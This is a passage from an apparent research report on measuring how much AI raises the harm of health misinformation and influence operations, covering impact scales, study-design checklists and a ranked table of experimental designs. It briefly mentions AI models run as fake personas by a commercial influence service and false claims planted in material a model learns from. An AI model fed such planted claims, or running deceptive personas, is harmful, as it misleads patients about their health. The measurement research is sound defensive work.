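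A tiny average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a video claims that a vaccine is deadly for children with egg allergies, whose parents make up 2% of the audience. Vaccination among those children falls from 70% to 65%, and the rate among other children doesn't change. The average fall across the whole audience is 0.1 percentage points, and a study would need 3.3 million people per group to detect it. A study that recruited only parents of children with egg allergies would need about 1,400 per group. Researchers who have some idea of whom a campaign would affect can therefore run much smaller studies and find harm that a survey of the general public would miss.

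An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups, because they partly cancel out. Winters and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Israel that promoted the HPV vaccine to mothers on social media. The promotion slightly raised uptake among girls from medium-to-low socioeconomic backgrounds but lowered it among girls from poorer ones.

### Frameworks for measuring impact

Investigators who find a campaign usually have no experiment to rely on, so they rate its likely impact from what they can observe. The best-known method, Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020), divides operations into six categories by how far they spread.

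| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One | The operation stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| Three | It spreads in several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

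Nimmo designed the scale so that analysts could compare operations as soon as they found them, without measuring any change in the audience's behaviour, and it works well for that. OpenAI, where Nimmo now investigates misuse, put the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three. It rated a smaller operation Category One because that operation, which had criticised American tariffs among other things, had not spread beyond X.

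The scale is much less informative about health campaigns. "Dr Huang's" video with 49 million views would probably be in Category Two if it stayed on Instagram, and so would a man who sells fake cancer cures in two small Facebook groups. Neither rating would rise if a customer died. The scale also doesn't measure uplift, because an operation gets the same rating whether people or AI wrote its posts.

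*Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025), by the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab, compares the Breakout Scale with five other frameworks. The group found that most of them blur potential impact, which analysts infer from reach and engagement, with effective impact, which means changes in attitudes or actions. All six involve some speculation because connecting a campaign with its consequences is so hard. Only the Breakout Scale and the group's own Impact-Risk Index give precise instructions for scoring. The latest version of that index treats AI-generated personas and mass translation as factors that amplify impact. This may be sensible for setting priorities, but researchers can't use the score to measure AI's uplift, because the assumption that AI makes a campaign more harmful is built into the index.

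*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, addresses the Breakout Scale's focus on virality, since some operations don't need a large audience. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used its model Claude to run fake personas that promoted political stories for paying clients, and suggested that analysts needed new ways to evaluate operations that work by building relationships. The proposed toolkit also covers conversations between individuals and AI, an operation's integration into communities, and false information inside models. All three matter in health, where a remedy seller's chatbot with 200 customers, a fake patient who spends a year in a lipedema support group, and false claims planted where a model will learn them would all score low on the Breakout Scale.

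One of the toolkit's stated aims is to assess the uplift from AI. Its case studies can show what to record, such as how long a fake patient kept up a conversation and what the other person did next. Measuring uplift would also require the same records for fake patients run by hand.

Lai and colleagues offer a checklist for designing a study instead of a scale for rating campaigns. They held a workshop with 16 investigators and researchers, who settled on four questions: whether the study can reliably detect AI-made content, what the baseline is, whether the system under study is fairly closed, like a hospital, or sprawling, like a society, and what else influences the outcome. They had first reviewed 86 publications from 2019 to 2024 about the harms of generative AI to public information. Only nine claimed to measure impact, and all nine were one-off surveys or laboratory experiments.

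The third question is especially useful for health because hospitals, pharmacies and insurers record what patients do, so the outcome of a health campaign is often easier to observe than that of an election campaign. A hospital that adopts an AI tool also knows when it was adopted and for whom, but in this case the cause is outside the hospital, on the patient's phone. Lai and colleagues point out that connecting what people asked a chatbot with what later happened to them would require data from both the AI company and the health service, which raises serious privacy problems.

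### The possible designs, ranked

The table ranks five ways of studying uplift by how much each can reveal about AI's effect on the public's health. A laboratory test ranks second because its results are reliable, though it answers only a small question. The designs below it address larger questions, but their results are doubtful.

| Rank | Design | What it can show | What it can't show | Data it needs | Ethical limits |
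|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised exposure on a platform | Effects on real behaviour, after displacement | Effects of AI content that nobody recognised | A platform's cooperation and regional health records | Nobody may assign people to see false cures |
| 2 | Laboratory test with a human-made comparison | Uplift in persuasion per view | Views, displacement and later behaviour | A few thousand participants and strong human material | Researchers must correct what they taught people |
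| 3 | Staggered tool releases | How access to a tool changes output and views | Whether the audience believed or acted | Release dates by language, and views before and after | Few, if the data contain only public posts |
| 4 | Before and after adoption | Change in one campaign's output and audience | Whether something else caused the change | The date of adoption and the campaign's own figures | Watching a live campaign lets it continue |
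| 5 | Simulation | What might happen under stated assumptions | How real people respond | A model and a lot of computing | Almost none |

The strongest evidence would come from a platform that randomly varied what people see, which is feasible on a large scale. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* describes an experiment in which Facebook showed users short videos of doctors and nurses asking them to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. Researchers randomly divided 820 US counties into two groups, and Facebook showed the videos in 75% of the postcode areas in one group and 25% in the other. The videos reached about 12 million people at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas. Phone location data showed that people in the counties where more areas saw the videos cut the distance they travelled before the holidays by about one percentage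 point more. The share who left home on the holiday itself did not change.

An ethical test of AI-generated doctors would have to remove videos rather than add them. A platform could hide the AI-generated doctors it recognises in a random half of regions, then compare how many people in each half collect their diabetes or blood pressure tablets. It could extend the change to the remaining regions a few weeks later, using a staggered design like that of Winters and colleagues in Ukraine, where half of the provinces had the campaign for ten weeks and the other half for five. The test wouldn't show anyone more misinformation than they see now, and every region would eventually have the protection.

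This design also measures displacement directly. People who no longer see AI-generated doctors will watch something else, and if they turn to human sellers of the same remedies, the number of tablets they collect won't change. The result would still understate the harm from AI if the platform recognised only 40% of the fake doctors, and a short trial would miss how sellers adapt over a year. The greatest obstacle is that platforms own the data and have little reason to publish a result showing that their recommendations made people ill. Meta did pay for the UNICEF trials, but those tested whether its advertising could do good.

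A platform could test the other half of the question with harmless material. For example, UNICEF might run vaccine advertisements written by AI in some regions and advertisements by its usual agency in others. The difference in results would measure how much AI helps an honest campaign. Detecting a difference of the size that the earlier calculations suggest would take millions of people. A campaign with 110 million people would be large enough if Facebook could assign individuals, not just regions, to each set of advertisements.

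Laboratory tests need far fewer people because they measure opinions straight after everyone has seen the message. Their value depends on the quality of the human comparison, as Google DeepMind's experiment with customer review cards shows. Lai and colleagues add that an experiment isolates one item as the cause of a belief, whereas in life people bring earlier opinions and see a claim many times in many places. Researchers can reduce the ethical problem by inventing the product, as DeepMind did with its supplements, since nobody can be harmed by believing in a remedy that doesn't exist. But they then learn little about how people respond to claims about a vaccine they already know.

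Researchers could use staggered releases, in which a tool reaches one language months before another. If a video generator gained a convincing Polish voice in March and a Czech one in September, they could compare fake doctors in the two languages between those months. Both audiences live through the same news, so the comparison would account for many other changes happening at the same time. Release dates by country would work less well because people can get around them, as the people behind the Burke Institute did when they connected through other countries to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in Russia. Comparing languages can also mislead, because companies tend to launch first in the languages with the most users, where misinformation may already be growing fastest. The jumps in AI-made posts on X after new image and video tools appeared are suggestive, but those tools reached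 most users at about the same time, leaving no comparison group.

Studies that compare a campaign before and after it adopts AI, such as the DCWeekly study, observe a real operation and its material. However, researchers need to know when the campaign adopted AI, which they usually learn only when the operators make a mistake, and anything else that changed that month could also explain a difference. In the UNICEF trial in Pakistan, for example, researchers could only compare the same districts before and during the campaign, so their estimate of its effect was compatible with anything from a 99% fall in vaccinations to a thirtyfold rise. Adding a similar campaign that never adopted AI would make a before-and-after study much stronger, but researchers would have to find two such similar campaigns and obtain view counts for both.

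Simulation avoids the ethical problem by replacing the public with language models. *IO Factory* (2026) describes a simulated social platform with 10,000 artificial civilians and, in some runs, 1,000 artificial operators who run an influence campaign. The researchers ran 13 matched pairs of simulations, one with the campaign and one without, so they know what would have happened without it. This comparison measures the effect of the whole campaign. Measuring AI's uplift would require a second run with operators limited to what people can do by hand. The civilians' opinions also change according to rules that the researchers wrote, with a model as judge. A simulated mother can't call the nurse who vaccinated her first child, and we can't know how much that matters until someone checks the results against a trial with real parents.
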